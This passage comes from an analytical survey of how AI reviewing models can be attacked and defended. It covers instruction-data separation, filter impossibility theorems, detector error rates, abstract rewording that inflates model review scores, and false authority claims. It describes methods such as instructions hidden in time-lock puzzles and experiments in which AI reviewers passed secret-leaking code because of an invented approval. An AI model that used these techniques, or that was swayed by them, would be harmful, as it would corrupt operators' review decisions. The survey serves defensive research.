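The researchers measured separation with SEP, a test with 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs. The test places an unrelated instruction, the probe, once among the instructions and once in the data. The separation score considers only the probes that a model carries out when they are among the instructions, and is the share of those that it does not carry out when they are in the data. ASIDE raised the score by between 12.3 and 44.1 percentage points. General usefulness stayed about the same, except that Mistral 7B carried out only 25.3 percent of the probes placed among its instructions, down from 45.0 percent.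 The researchers attribute that drop to a brittle test.

ASIDE also reduced the average attack success rate on four fixed sets of indirect injections, from 14.7 to 4.9 percent, from 15.3 to 8.8, from 45.6 to 28.1 and from 45 to 36. To check that the rotation was responsible, the team restored the unrotated vectors for the probes in the data. The model then carried out almost twice as many probes.

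The models differ widely, which the averages don't show. These are the figures for five of the six models on the in-domain version of the StruQ benchmark, one of the harder sets.

| Model | Separation score with ASIDE | Attack success without ASIDE | Attack success with ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 43.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 81.0% | 44.3% | 43.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 80.9% | 45.3% | 31.4% |
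| Qwen3 8B | 71.4% | 47.0% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.1% | 60.3% | 34.7% |

Llama 3.1 8B has the highest separation score in the table, but two attacks in five still worked on it, so a good separation score is a poor substitute for testing attacks directly. Qwen3 8B improved the most, although its figure without ASIDE varied widely between training runs. On the sixth model, Mistral 7B, attack success fell from 33.4 to 9.6 percent.

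These results also bear on the inseparability theorem. A classifier could distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens in an ASIDE model with 100 percent accuracy from the first layer, so the provenance error there was zero on the test prompts, but many attacks still succeeded. Information about each token's source is evidently not enough, because the model still has to learn from examples how to treat each kind. The finite-coverage lemma applies to that learning as much as it does to an ordinary model's.

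All tests of ASIDE used fixed sets of attacks. Nobody appears to have published an attack designed against it, so its success rate against an adaptive attacker is unknown.

A newer design, described in *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026), marks the tokens and also changes the attention step. It labels every token with one of four origins: the operator, the model itself, the user or other trusted material, or untrusted sources. The model adds a learned vector for each label. When the model's own tokens or the user's tokens attend to an untrusted token, the model also subtracts a number δ from the score that determines that token's weight. Each reduction of 1 in the score divides the token's weight, relative to the others, by about 2.7. With δ = 10, for instance, an untrusted token would get about 1/22,000 of the weight of a trusted token with the same original score.

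Zhang and colleagues tested their modified Llama 3 8B against two kinds of adaptive attack in which the attacker had full access to the model's weights. Each kind succeeded about half the time against the original model and less than 2 percent of the time against the modified one. Against a model fine-tuned on the same attack data but without the new components, they succeeded 3.2 and 19.7 percent of the time. When the team switched off the subtraction in the finished model, fixed attacks succeeded 68 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the test set, so most of the protection came from that component.

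The result is impressive but would be hard to transfer to a reviewing model. In Zhang and colleagues' training attacks, and in the matching test set, only the injected passage was labeled untrusted, while the document around it counted as trusted. Software that could label text so precisely would already have found the injection. A company reviewing code from strangers would have to label the entire change untrusted, and the model would then give almost no attention to the code it is supposed to review. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method suppresses legitimate material along with attacks, and suggest finer labels or weaker suppression combined with a detector.

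Blocking all attention to untrusted text would provide noninterference, meaning that untrusted input has no effect on a protected output. That might be acceptable for summarizing trusted files, but a reviewing model with this property would return the same verdict on every submission. If attention to untrusted text were only reduced, the model would still depend on training to distinguish a reason for approval from a request for approval.

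## Whether a filter in front of the reviewer can catch everything

An operator who cannot rely on the reviewer to ignore planted instructions can filter submissions before the reviewer runs. The filter could rewrite a submission, for example by deleting a suspicious sentence, or block it. Several research groups have proved that various kinds of filters cannot be perfect. These proofs matter less in practice than the papers' titles suggest, because each relies on assumptions that a real filter may not meet.

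### The defense trilemma

Bhatt and colleagues study filters that rewrite their input. They give every input x a risk score f(x) and choose a threshold τ. An input is safe if f(x) < τ and unsafe if f(x) > τ. The filter D replaces each input x with another input, D(x), which the model then reads. An operator would like D to have three properties:

- Continuity: a small change in x causes only a small change in D(x).
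- Utility preservation: D(x) = x for every safe x, so the filter leaves harmless material alone.
- Completeness: f(D(x)) < τ for every x, so the model never reads anything risky.

The trilemma is that no filter can have all three properties. It assumes that some inputs are safe and others unsafe, that f is also continuous, and that the space of inputs is connected, which roughly means it has no gaps.

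To prove this, suppose D is continuous and leaves safe inputs unchanged. Because the space has no gaps, some point z is not safe but has safe inputs arbitrarily close to it. Those inputs have risks below τ, so f(z) is at most τ. Since z is not safe, f(z) is also at least τ, so it equals τ. D leaves the nearby safe inputs unchanged, so by continuity it leaves z unchanged too. The risk after filtering is therefore f(D(z)) = f(z) = τ, which is not below τ, so D is not complete.

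Bhatt and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, so a logical error is unlikely. But Lean cannot check whether the proofs' assumptions describe real filters.

A one-line example shows how little the theorem may matter. Let the inputs be the numbers from 0 to 1, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5, and let the filter be:

D(x) = min(x, 1 − x)

The filter leaves an input of 0.3 unchanged and maps 0.8 to 0.2. It is continuous, leaves every safe input alone and makes every strictly unsafe input safe. It fails only at the threshold, 0.5, which it leaves unchanged. If an input exactly at the threshold does no harm, the theorem is true but poses no practical problem. Bhatt and colleagues accept this and advise operators to put the threshold where borderline behavior is harmless.

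The operator can also remove the failure by giving up a little utility. The filter D(x) = 0.8 × min(x, 1 − x) lowers the risk of safe inputs by up to 0.1 and leaves no input with a risk above 0.4. A further theorem in the paper implies that no continuous filter can achieve a lower maximum without changing the risk of safe inputs more, because a continuous filter that changes it by at most ε must leave some input with a risk of at least τ − ε.

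### When a whole region stays unsafe

A failure at one point is not much of a threat, so Bhatt and colleagues add a theorem about whole regions. This one needs a steepness condition, which involves three rates:

- G is how fast the risk rises from z in the steepest direction.
- K is the most by which the filter can stretch the distance between two inputs.
- ℓ is the most by which the filter changes the risk for each unit of distance it moves an input.

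Consider an input x at distance r from z. The filter leaves z in place, so D(x) is at most Kr from z, and the filter has moved x by at most (K + 1)r. It has therefore lowered the risk by at most ℓ(K + 1)r, and x stays unsafe if:

f(x) > τ + ℓ(K + 1)r

Inputs like this exist near z whenever G > ℓ(K + 1). Because f is continuous, each has a small unsafe region around it.

K is at least 1, since the filter doesn't change the distances between safe inputs. The risk must therefore rise more than twice as fast as the filter can lower it. In the example above, G, K and ℓ are all 1, and 1 is not greater than 2, so no unsafe region remains. More generally, the condition fails for a filter that moves inputs in the direction where the risk changes fastest, because ℓ is then as large as it can be. It holds for filters that are unlikely to work well because they move inputs mostly in directions where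 the risk hardly changes.

The tests on real models do not make the theorem more persuasive. Bhatt and colleagues mapped the risk of prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, on a 25-by-25 grid. One axis was how indirectly a prompt asked for unsafe content, and the other was how much it appealed to authority. In the largest run, 82 cells had data, and 66 of those were unsafe.

The main runs used the filter D(x) = x, which changes nothing. The theorem correctly predicted that 66 cells would stay unsafe. But ℓ is 0 for this filter, so the theorem's condition reduces to f(x) > τ, which just means that the input was already unsafe.

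For a less trivial test, the team designed a filter that moved every cell at an angle of 89.5 degrees to the direction in which the risk fell fastest. Afterwards 68 cells were unsafe. The team had used the theorem to predict three of these, with no false predictions, and the theorem isn't meant to identify every cell that stays unsafe. Still, three cells are weak evidence, especially since the researchers built the filter to satisfy the theorem's condition.

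They also tried filters that could move each unsafe cell a limited number of grid steps toward safety. With a limit of one step, 55 cells stayed unsafe, compared with 47 at two steps, 29 at three, 3 at five and none at eight. These filters are not continuous, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The team calculated these results on the map and did not test whether software could rewrite real prompts this way. The map also measured requests for unsafe content, not attempts to change a reviewer's verdict.

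### Filters for real text

Two documents can differ by a single letter, with no document between them, so the point z in the proof may not correspond to any document. Suppose the only possible inputs in the numerical example are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The filter min(x, 1 − x) then makes all ten safe and leaves the ones that were already safe unchanged. Bhatt and colleagues reply that one can always draw a continuous risk function through a finite set of measurements, and that the theorem holds for any such function. This is correct, but the point where the filter fails may lie between documents, in which case an attacker could not submit it.

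The paper also proves a version for finite sets of inputs that doesn't need continuity. Suppose a filter D leaves safe inputs unchanged and makes every unsafe input safe. Take any unsafe input u. Since D(u) is safe, the filter leaves it unchanged, so D(D(u)) = D(u). The filter therefore gives u and D(u) the same output, even though they are different inputs, one unsafe and the other safe.

The operator of a reviewing model often wants the filter to merge inputs. If u is a paper with a hidden request for praise and D(u) is the same paper without it, the request cannot affect the verdict. Printing and scanning a court filing merges inputs in the same way. Bhatt and colleagues describe merging as the way the defense works rather than as a failure.

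Merging has drawbacks. Nobody can tell from the filtered text whether the submission contained an attack, so an operator who wants to investigate has to keep the original. The filter may also remove legitimate content. For example, a paper about prompt injection may quote injections, and a filter that deleted them would give the reviewer an incomplete paper.

The trilemma also assumes that the filter always gives the model something to read. A real filter can refuse a submission or send it to a person. Bhatt and colleagues say that their theorem does not cover either option, or blocklists and other filters whose response changes abruptly at a threshold. However, a filter that refuses submissions may also turn away good ones.

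### The price of refusing

Suppose the software company from the earlier example puts a detector in front of its reviewer. The detector catches 95 percent of injections and wrongly flags 1 percent of clean changes. Of the 10,000 changes a year, 50 contain an injection, so the expected results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with an injection | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| Clean changes | 99.5 | 9,850.5 |

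The detector misses 2.5 attacks a year and raises 99.5 false alarms. It wrongly flags only 1 percent of clean changes, but there are 199 clean changes for every attack, so only 32 percent of the flagged changes contain an injection. If the company rejects whatever the detector flags, it loses about 100 good changes a year to stop about 48 attacks. If it sends the flagged changes to a person, that person has to check 147 a year, about two thirds of them clean.

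A more sensitive setting might catch 99 percent of injections but flag 5 percent of clean changes. The detector would then miss one attack every two years and raise 497.5 false alarms a year, and only 9 percent of its flags would be correct. The company can raise the sensitivity further, but unless some setting separates attacks from clean changes perfectly, it can catch every attack only by also flagging some clean changes.

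### Undecidable questions

Some researchers argue that no algorithm could perfectly separate injections from harmless text. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) made an early version of this argument in *LLM Censorship*, using Rice's theorem. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

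In code review, for example, no filter can always tell whether a program will delete the user's files. For any program P that never deletes files itself, someone could write a new program that runs P and then deletes everything. The new program deletes files only if P finishes, so a filter that was always right could be used to determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

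This argument requires the filter to be right about every possible program, including programs of any length that can use unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't technically apply to real inputs and computers, which are finite. They still consider it relevant because checking what programs do is difficult in practice, as decades of work on virus detection show.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) states the limit more exactly. When any finite text can occur, a guard that blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether a text is forbidden. If the policy is undecidable, every guard misjudges infinitely many texts, and a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted texts.

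A guard that makes infinitely many errors can still be wrong on only a tiny share of the texts it actually receives, and Amer and colleagues emphasize that their theorem sets no minimum average error. They also point out that a perfect guard can exist when texts have a maximum length. In principle, it could look up each text in a finite list of correct answers, but the list would be far too long to write for texts of any useful length.

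These results are more about judging code than about catching injections. It is hard for any reviewer, human or machine, to tell whether a program is harmful, even if nobody has planted an instruction. But software can determine whether a passage changes a reviewing model's verdict by running the model with and without the passage and comparing the verdicts. This question is decidable because a model with a limit on its output always finishes. The comparison doesn't show whether the passage was a manipulation or a good reason, but that difficulty doesn't come from Rice's theorem.

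Glukhov and colleagues have another impossibility result, which does apply to texts of limited length but concerns filtering a model's output. It assumes that the model can encode its output in any way a user describes, and that the filter doesn't know which encodings the recipient can reverse. Any permitted output could then be an encoded version of a forbidden one, so the filter has to block everything or nothing. This matters little for a reviewer that can only answer "approve" or "reject", because those answers leave almost no room for a coded message, and the operator's concern is that the reviewer may approve something it should reject.

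### Filters that are faster than the model

Even if a perfect filter exists, it may be too slow to use. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that need much less computation than the model they protect. They think operators will want such a filter because one as powerful as the model could replace the model, and would itself have to be made safe.

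Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. In the best-known kind, the puzzle consists of a number r and a large number n, which is the product of two secret primes. The solution is:

r^(2^t) mod n

An attacker can hide an instruction behind a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not, so the filter cannot distinguish the resulting prompt from an innocent one. One such puzzle is to start with a number r, square it, take the remainder after dividing by the product of two secret primes, and repeat this on the result until it has been done t times. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut, but everyone else apparently has to do the steps in sequence, and using more computers doesn't help.

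The theorem depends on several assumptions. Time-lock puzzles must exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. Innocent prompts must be varied enough to conceal a puzzle. The filter must be much faster than the model and have no access to its internal workings. Most importantly, Ball and colleagues designed the model in the proof to look for hidden puzzles, solve them and follow what it finds. The theorem therefore shows that a fast filter cannot protect some possible models, but it doesn't show that any reviewer people use is among them.

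Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model's behavior may be contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them. One example they give is a 2016 attack on programs on the Ethereum blockchain, in which thieves took more than $60 million. This is a good reason not to dismiss the theorem, but it is not evidence that ordinary reviewers have the weakness.

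The assumption about speed is unnecessary if the model and the attacker share a secret key. In that case, under a weaker cryptographic assumption, no filter that runs in a feasible amount of time can recognize the attacks. Someone would have to build the model to cooperate with attackers, so this could concern a company that gets its reviewer from a supplier it does not trust.

Another of their theorems covers filters that rewrite prompts, like those in the trilemma. It uses watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that identify a text as a particular model's work. If a watermark can survive a certain class of edits, an attacker can make an instruction survive a filter limited to those edits. The attack again needs a specially designed model, and also a watermark that durable. Ball and colleagues say nobody can yet build a fully provable one.

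The assumption about speed suits a chatbot better than a code reviewer. People won't wait long for a chatbot, but a company that reviews 10,000 changes a year could let its filter do as much computation as the reviewer. The main theorem would not apply to that filter, or to one that reads the reviewer's internal vectors.

### Claims that a filter cannot check

A filter may also lack information that no amount of computation can supply. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) argues that no fixed policy can stop every attack that misrepresents the context without also blocking some legitimate requests.

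Suppose a contributor's note says that the project's head of security has already approved an unusual permission in the code. The change should pass if the note is true and fail if it is false. A filter that sees only the note has to treat both cases alike, so it will make a mistake in one of them. If the filter can look up the approval in the project's own records, it can verify this claim, but the contributor can make a different claim that the records don't cover.

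This argument requires a true claim and a false one that the filter cannot tell apart. The paper's formal theorem does not prove that such a pair always exists, because that depends on what the system can verify in a given deployment. Such pairs seem easy to find for a reviewing model, since submissions are full of claims that take a lot of work to check. This argument is therefore more relevant to reviewers than the trilemma or the time-lock puzzles, although it is less precise.

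### Whether one model can guard another

Many detectors are language models themselves. Lakera, a company that sells a different kind of detector, argues that language-model detectors have the same weakness as the models they protect, because an attacker can plant instructions for them too. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) makes the same objection and adds that a fast detector has to be less capable than the model it protects, while an equally capable one makes every request slower and more expensive.

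Red Hat also claims that researchers have proved such filters will always be vulnerable, because attackers can hide injections in forms that smaller models cannot decode. But Ball and colleagues proved only that some specially designed models have this problem if certain cryptographic assumptions hold.

When a detector is placed in front of a reviewer, a successful attack has to get past the detector and also sway the reviewer. It is therefore misleading to say of this setup that using separate models doubles the attack surface, as an essay quoted on Willison's blog (2025) does. Suppose the detector misses a share m of attacks, and a share r would succeed against the reviewer alone. If the two fail independently, a share m × r succeeds. If they fail on the same attacks, the share is the smaller of m and r.

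For the software company, m is 5 percent. With r at 10 percent, the detector cuts the number of bad changes approved each year from five to 0.25 if the failures are independent. The number falls only to 2.5 if every attack that the detector misses also sways the reviewer. A shared weakness can therefore remove most of the detector's benefit. Having the detector is still no worse than having none, unless the company relaxes its other checks because of it.

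Lakera recommends a classifier trained only to recognize attacks. Since it doesn't follow instructions, an attacker can't simply tell it to return "clean", but it can still misclassify a text. Lakera also values that its classifier always gives the same result for the same input. This makes testing easier, but a text that gets through once will get through every time. The company's article gives no measured error rates.

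*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) describes a detector that Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, uses to protect public-service chatbots. The detector is an ordinary language model with detailed instructions to set aside any fictional or academic framing, classify the request, draft a verdict and criticize the draft before giving a final answer.

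Le and colleagues tested it on 770 harmless prompts from real chatbots and 159 attacks that GPT-4o wrote and repeatedly revised to work against those chatbots. They also tested other language models with the same instructions and some classifiers trained to detect attacks. The counts below are calculated from the rates they report.

| Detector | Attacks caught (of 159) | Harmless prompts flagged (of 770) | Seconds per prompt |
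|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, a trained classifier | 25 | 37 | 0.04 |
| ProtectAI, a trained classifier | 63 | 133 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the model in use | 138 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, preview version | 146 | 37 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 125 | 3 | 4.0 |

The language models did much better than the two classifiers, so the classifiers' immunity to instructions did not make them good detectors. Lakera's product was not in the test. Le and colleagues designed both the winning detector and the test, and one of their other results looks wrong. By their figures, Amazon's commercial detector flagged 767 of the 770 harmless prompts but caught only 59 attacks. A product that did this in ordinary use would be worthless, so the team may have set it up or scored it incorrectly.

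At the same rates, GovTech's detector would miss 6.6 of the software company's 50 attacks and flag about 388 of its 9,950 clean changes. In the test, 82 percent of the prompts it flagged were attacks. At the company, only 10 percent of the flagged changes would be attacks, because attacks make up 0.5 percent of the company's changes, compared with 17 percent of the test prompts. The company might get fewer false alarms, since GovTech deliberately included harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

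Le and colleagues also combined the verdicts of several language models and measured the results by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, rising as a detector catches more attacks and falling as it raises more false alarms. The best single model scored 0.880, the best pair 0.896 and the best group of three 0.901. Every group of four did worse than the best three of its members. If the models made unrelated mistakes, combining them should probably have helped more. The paper doesn't report which attacks each model missed, so this is only a hint that they tend to miss the same ones.

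The test also can't settle the objection from Lakera and Red Hat, which concerns attackers who write to fool the detector as well as the model. GPT-4o revised the test's attacks only to fool the chatbots, so the rates apply to attackers who ignore the detector. The attacks were also written as prompts from a user rather than as instructions inside a paper or a code change.

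## Manipulation that contains no instruction

Authors could manipulate even a reviewing model that never followed instructions inside a submission, by making their work look better than it is. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this judgment manipulation and distinguishes it from attacks in which a model mistakes data for a command. The data can sway the model's decision because the model has to read it to decide.

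### Searching for a higher score

The argument that every realistic reviewer is open to this has three premises:

- The reviewer's verdict depends on the text of the submission.
- The author chooses that text.
- The reviewer's score differs from the work's true merit by an amount that varies with the wording, even between versions of equal merit.

So some versions of a paper score higher than others that are just as good, and the author can look for the higher-scoring ones. If the reviewer overrated every version by exactly one point, the author could raise the score only by improving the paper.

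The author can do this search without knowing how the model works. Suppose an author writes 20 equally good versions of an abstract, and the model's average scores for them follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of half a point. The highest of 20 such scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the author can expect to gain about 0.9 points by submitting that version. With 100 versions, the expected gain is about 1.25 points. The author needs a way to score the versions, such as access to the same model or a similar one.

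An accurate enough reviewer would limit the gain. If score and merit never differ by more than e points on any text, then:

score(x′) − score(x) ≤ 2e, for any two texts x and x′ of equal merit

If the reviewer's score is never wrong by more than e, revising a paper can raise its score by at most 2e more than the revision deserves. At worst, the reviewer underrates the original by e and overrates the new version by e. This would be a guarantee, but it requires a limit on the reviewer's largest error. Tests on ordinary papers usually measure the average error, and an author who tries many versions is looking for one that the reviewer overrates by an unusually large amount.

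### Noninterference

The computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference in 1982. In its original use, for protecting secrets, it means that people without clearance see the same outputs whatever the secret inputs are. Protecting a verdict from tampering reverses the roles. For a reviewer with operator's instructions s and submission u, the property is:

V(s, u) = V(s, u′), for every s and every pair of submissions u and u′

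A reviewer with this property would have to give a sound paper and a fraudulent one the same verdict. If 30 percent of submissions deserve acceptance, it can be right at most 70 percent of the time, which it would do by rejecting every paper.

*PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting an agent's stored memories, shows how strict the property is. When a separate model searches the untrusted memories, the main agent gets the same placeholder whether the search failed or found nothing useful, because an attacker could otherwise send it a signal even through an error message.

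Practical systems allow an exception to noninterference called endorsement, a step that accepts an untrusted value as trustworthy. In *PerMIT*, a value derived from untrusted text can reach a sensitive action only after the user confirms it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal language for describing agents, can relax noninterference for integrity only through its "endorse" command. Approving a code change is also an endorsement. A proof of noninterference can therefore cover the software around a reviewer, but it has to make an exception for the reviewer's verdict.

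*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* sets a more suitable goal for a reviewer. The decision should depend only on content relevant to the task. But someone still has to decide what is relevant, which is difficult for some submissions.

### Four cases

Four examples show where prompt injection ends and ordinary persuasion begins. The table assumes a reviewer that separates instructions from data perfectly.

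| What the author does | Would the separation stop it? | Should it affect the verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Embeds a command to approve the work | Yes | No |
| Falsely claims that someone already approved a code change | No | No, though a true claim might |
| Rewords an abstract until a model scores it higher | No | No |
| Honestly rewrites an abstract to make it clearer | No | Yes, if clarity is one of the criteria |

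Only the embedded command is clearly a prompt injection.

The false claim is a statement of fact, so it belongs with the data, but a reviewer that treats it purely as data still has to decide whether to believe it. A reliable label showing that the contributor wrote the claim would help, since contributors shouldn't be able to vouch for their own work. A real message may combine a false claim with a request to skip a check, and perfectly separating instructions from data would neutralize only the request.

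The two abstracts are harder to tell apart. An author who revises for human readers and one who runs drafts through a model until the score goes up could arrive at the same text. A filter that sees only the text could not then block one abstract and allow the other.

*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about presentation in general. The same edit can clarify a paper's contribution or exaggerate it, depending on whether it fits the underlying science. A reviewer can determine that only by judging the science. Reviewers also can't ignore presentation where conferences require them to assess it, as the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) does by asking for a presentation score on its review form.

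### Reworded abstracts

In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much replacing only a paper's abstract can change a model's rating. Their sample consisted of 40 papers that ICLR had rejected, 40 mostly AI-written papers that another conference had rejected, and 20 papers from the journal *Nature Communications*. The main results are for the 80 rejected papers, in which the abstract made up about 3.5 percent of the text.

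An automated search reworded each abstract in three ways: rephrasing it without changing its meaning, writing a new one from a summary of the paper, and exaggerating the paper's contribution. For each method, the search usually tried 20 versions and kept the one that the reviewing model, either Gemini 3 Flash or GPT 5.4 Mini, rated highest. The team then compared eight reviews of the original paper with eight of the version with the reworded abstract, and counted a success if the new ratings were higher at the 5 percent significance level.

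When the team combined the three methods by taking the best result for each paper, about 38 percent of the attempts succeeded. The average rating of the successfully reworded papers rose by 1.31 points on a ten-point scale with Gemini 3 Flash and by 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. These averages exclude the failed attempts. If the other papers gained nothing, the average gain across all papers would be about 0.5 and 0.3 points, respectively.

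Chance doesn't explain the 38 percent, because three tests per paper at the 5 percent level could produce false successes for at most 15 percent of papers. Li and colleagues also report that more than 60 percent of papers received a higher average rating, significant or not. This is much weaker evidence, because if rewording had no effect and there were no ties, at least one of the three reworded versions would still average higher than the original for about three quarters of papers.

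Papers that the model had at first clearly rejected were easier to improve, with a success rate above 50 percent. On the *Nature Communications* papers, which were harder, the team tried only new abstracts written from a summary. These succeeded for four of the 20 papers with Gemini 3 Flash and for one with GPT 5.4 Mini, which is what chance alone would produce at the 5 percent level. The *Nature Communications* papers were about twice as long, so the abstract was a smaller part of what the model read.

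A search took about five minutes and cost about one dollar for a typical conference paper. That appears to be the price of one method, so trying all three would cost about three dollars. The new abstracts also raised ratings with models and review instructions that the search had not used, although less often. An author therefore doesn't need to know which model a journal or referee uses.

The scores for soundness and contribution rose more than the score for presentation, although the experiments were the same, so better writing can't easily account for the whole increase. Abstracts written from a summary were also slightly less fluent than the originals by an automated measure. But that method was the most effective, and its instructions asked for clarity, accuracy and no exaggeration, so some of these abstracts may have been better than the originals. Li and colleagues treat the papers'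 merit as unchanged because only the abstract changed, so their successes probably include some honest clarification as well as manipulation.

An author can gain more by revising more of the paper. Yang and colleagues used an automated search to revise the presentation throughout more than 500 papers while keeping the data, figures, equations and results fixed. Ratings from three models rose by an average of 1.21 points, this time with the failures included, and 75.1 percent of papers gained at least one point. On a subset of the papers, the team also tried an earlier method from *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), which changes only the abstract and succeeded for 30 to 37 percent.

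In one example, a paper's rating rose from 3 (a rejection) to 6 (just above the acceptance threshold), though the paper still tested the same five methods on the same two datasets. The original review criticized the small number of datasets, while the new one toned down that criticism and listed how the datasets complemented each other as a strength.

However, the revisions often changed more than style. When three people compared 30 pairs of original and revised papers without knowing which was which, they judged that only 20 had kept the same scientific content. On a scale from 0 (materially different) to 2 (preserved), the main claims and conclusions scored 0.97. Some of the gain may therefore have come from making stronger claims from the same evidence, which is closer to making a false claim than to rewording.

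The underlying research still limited the rating. Ratings for papers with concrete gaps in their experiments tended to stop rising at about 5.0 to 5.5, below the 6 that means a paper is just good enough to accept.

### False claims of approval

In *They'll Verify. They Just Won't Act*, Sidot (2026) tested a false claim in a software pipeline with five models from three providers. One model sorted requests, another wrote the code, and a scanner, a reviewer and an approver checked it before release. Each attack was a request from outside the company for a feature that would also leak the program's secrets. In some runs, the request falsely claimed that the company had already approved it. The experiment used invented secrets and a simulated release.

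Of the 280 runs, 120 used a plain request with all the checks in place, and the pipeline released the harmful code in eight of them. With the false claim, it released the code in four of 40 runs. When Sidot removed the scanner and kept the false claim, the pipeline released the code in 18 of 40. The remaining runs tested other questions, such as whether the first model would reveal its instructions.

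Some of the later models mentioned in their notes that the code sent out data that should have stayed private, but they cited the invented approval and passed the change. Separating instructions from data would not have prevented this, because the models relied on a false claim rather than an instruction. A detector that searched the code for dangerous patterns flagged none of the 40 changes in the runs that included both the false claim and the scanner.

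The rates don't establish Sidot's conclusion that the appeal to authority was decisive. The scanner passed about 80 percent of the changes that came with the false claim and 65 percent of those that came with the plain request. With samples of this size, that difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Removing the scanner had a much larger effect, but there was no test of the plain request without the scanner, so it is unclear how much the false claim contributed to those 18 releases.

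The experiment also covered only one scenario with one set of models, several of them old by July 2026. Sidot works for Senthex, the company whose firewall recorded the runs. The paper recommends a control that tracks where each request came from and acts before the other models see it, but does not test one.

Other evidence on code review is mixed. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) reports that a misleading description of a change can cause reviewing models to miss known vulnerabilities, and that the models found those vulnerabilities when the description was removed. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites Thornton, who found that misleading comments had no significant effect on frontier models in a test with 100 samples.

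### Human reviewers are persuadable too

Human referees also respond to confident claims and good presentation, and they often disagree. A 2021 experiment at NeurIPS suggested that other referees would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. It would therefore be unfair to reject reviewing models just because they can be persuaded. But manipulating a model takes less effort and is easier to repeat, and the same trick can work wherever that model is used.

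Even a single automated rewrite can raise a paper's ratings from reviewing models. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite 60 conference papers at about 25 cents each. Ratings rose by 0.45 points on average across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting models and reviewing models. One of the four sets of instructions asked for an attack on the reviewer, so the average doesn't measure the effect of style alone, but the gains were significant for nearly every combination.

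An author can also make many attempts on a model in private. In the study by Li and colleagues, each search normally used 20 abstracts with six trial reviews each, or 120 reviews. If a human referee spent three hours on each review, the same search would take 360 hours, and the referee would notice what the author was doing. Authors can send a rejected paper to another journal, but they get far fewer attempts that way and usually face different referees.

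Baumann and colleagues argue that human errors partly cancel out because different referees have different weaknesses, while models tend to share theirs. Suppose each of k reviewers makes errors with variance σ², and the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is ρ. The variance of their average error is then:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

If one reviewer's typical error, σ, is one point and the errors are independent, the average of three reviewers has a typical error of 0.58 points. If the correlation between errors, ρ, is 0.5, the typical error is 0.82 points, and adding more reviewers can't reduce it below 0.71. The effects of manipulation add up in a similar way. A revision that raises one of three reviewers' scores by a point raises the average by a third of a point. If all three reviewers use the same model and the revision raises each score by a point, the average rises by the full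 point.

In Baumann and colleagues' data, ratings from different models correlated at 0.49 with each other but at only 0.15 with human ratings. The agreement between models doesn't directly measure shared errors, because good reviewers should also agree about good papers. But if the models agreed mainly because they recognized the qualities that human referees value, their ratings should have been closer to the human ones. Human ratings also predicted the final decisions better than model ratings did, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because human ratings help determine those decisions.

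Baumann and colleagues go too far when they say that no attack on human referees is universal. Exaggerated claims can probably impress many people, and groups of referees sometimes collude. But the same few words might change the verdicts of all copies of one model in the same way, which doesn't happen with human referees.

Using several different models would reduce this problem but probably not remove it. In one comparison by Yang and colleagues, revised papers gained an average of 1.42 points when reviewed by the model used in the search, and 0.88 points, about 60 percent as much, when reviewed by a different one.

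## Hardening methods and how they fare against adaptive attackers

Hardening is meant to make a reviewing model resist planted instructions. It can do little about an abstract that an author has reworded to score well, since the text contains no such instructions. Developers try to defend against planted instructions by changing the prompt, training the model, adding a few special tokens to the input, or running a detector alongside the reviewer.

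### Changing the prompt

The easiest method is to tell the model which part of its input to distrust. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes two ways to do this. In delimiting, software puts a symbol before and after the submission, and the operator tells the model not to obey anything in between. In datamarking, software inserts a special token throughout the submission, so that passages in the middle are marked too. Operators also use reminders, which tell the model to ignore commands in the material that follows, and sandwiches, which repeat the task after the submission.

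Datamarking may work more by disrupting injections than by marking text as data. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserts a token every eight characters in emails. It worked mainly by breaking up the injection's tokens, which made the model less likely to act on the injection but left the email clear enough to summarize. The developers expected it to work poorly against attacks in some languages. The method might also do more harm in code review, where the model has to read every character correctly.

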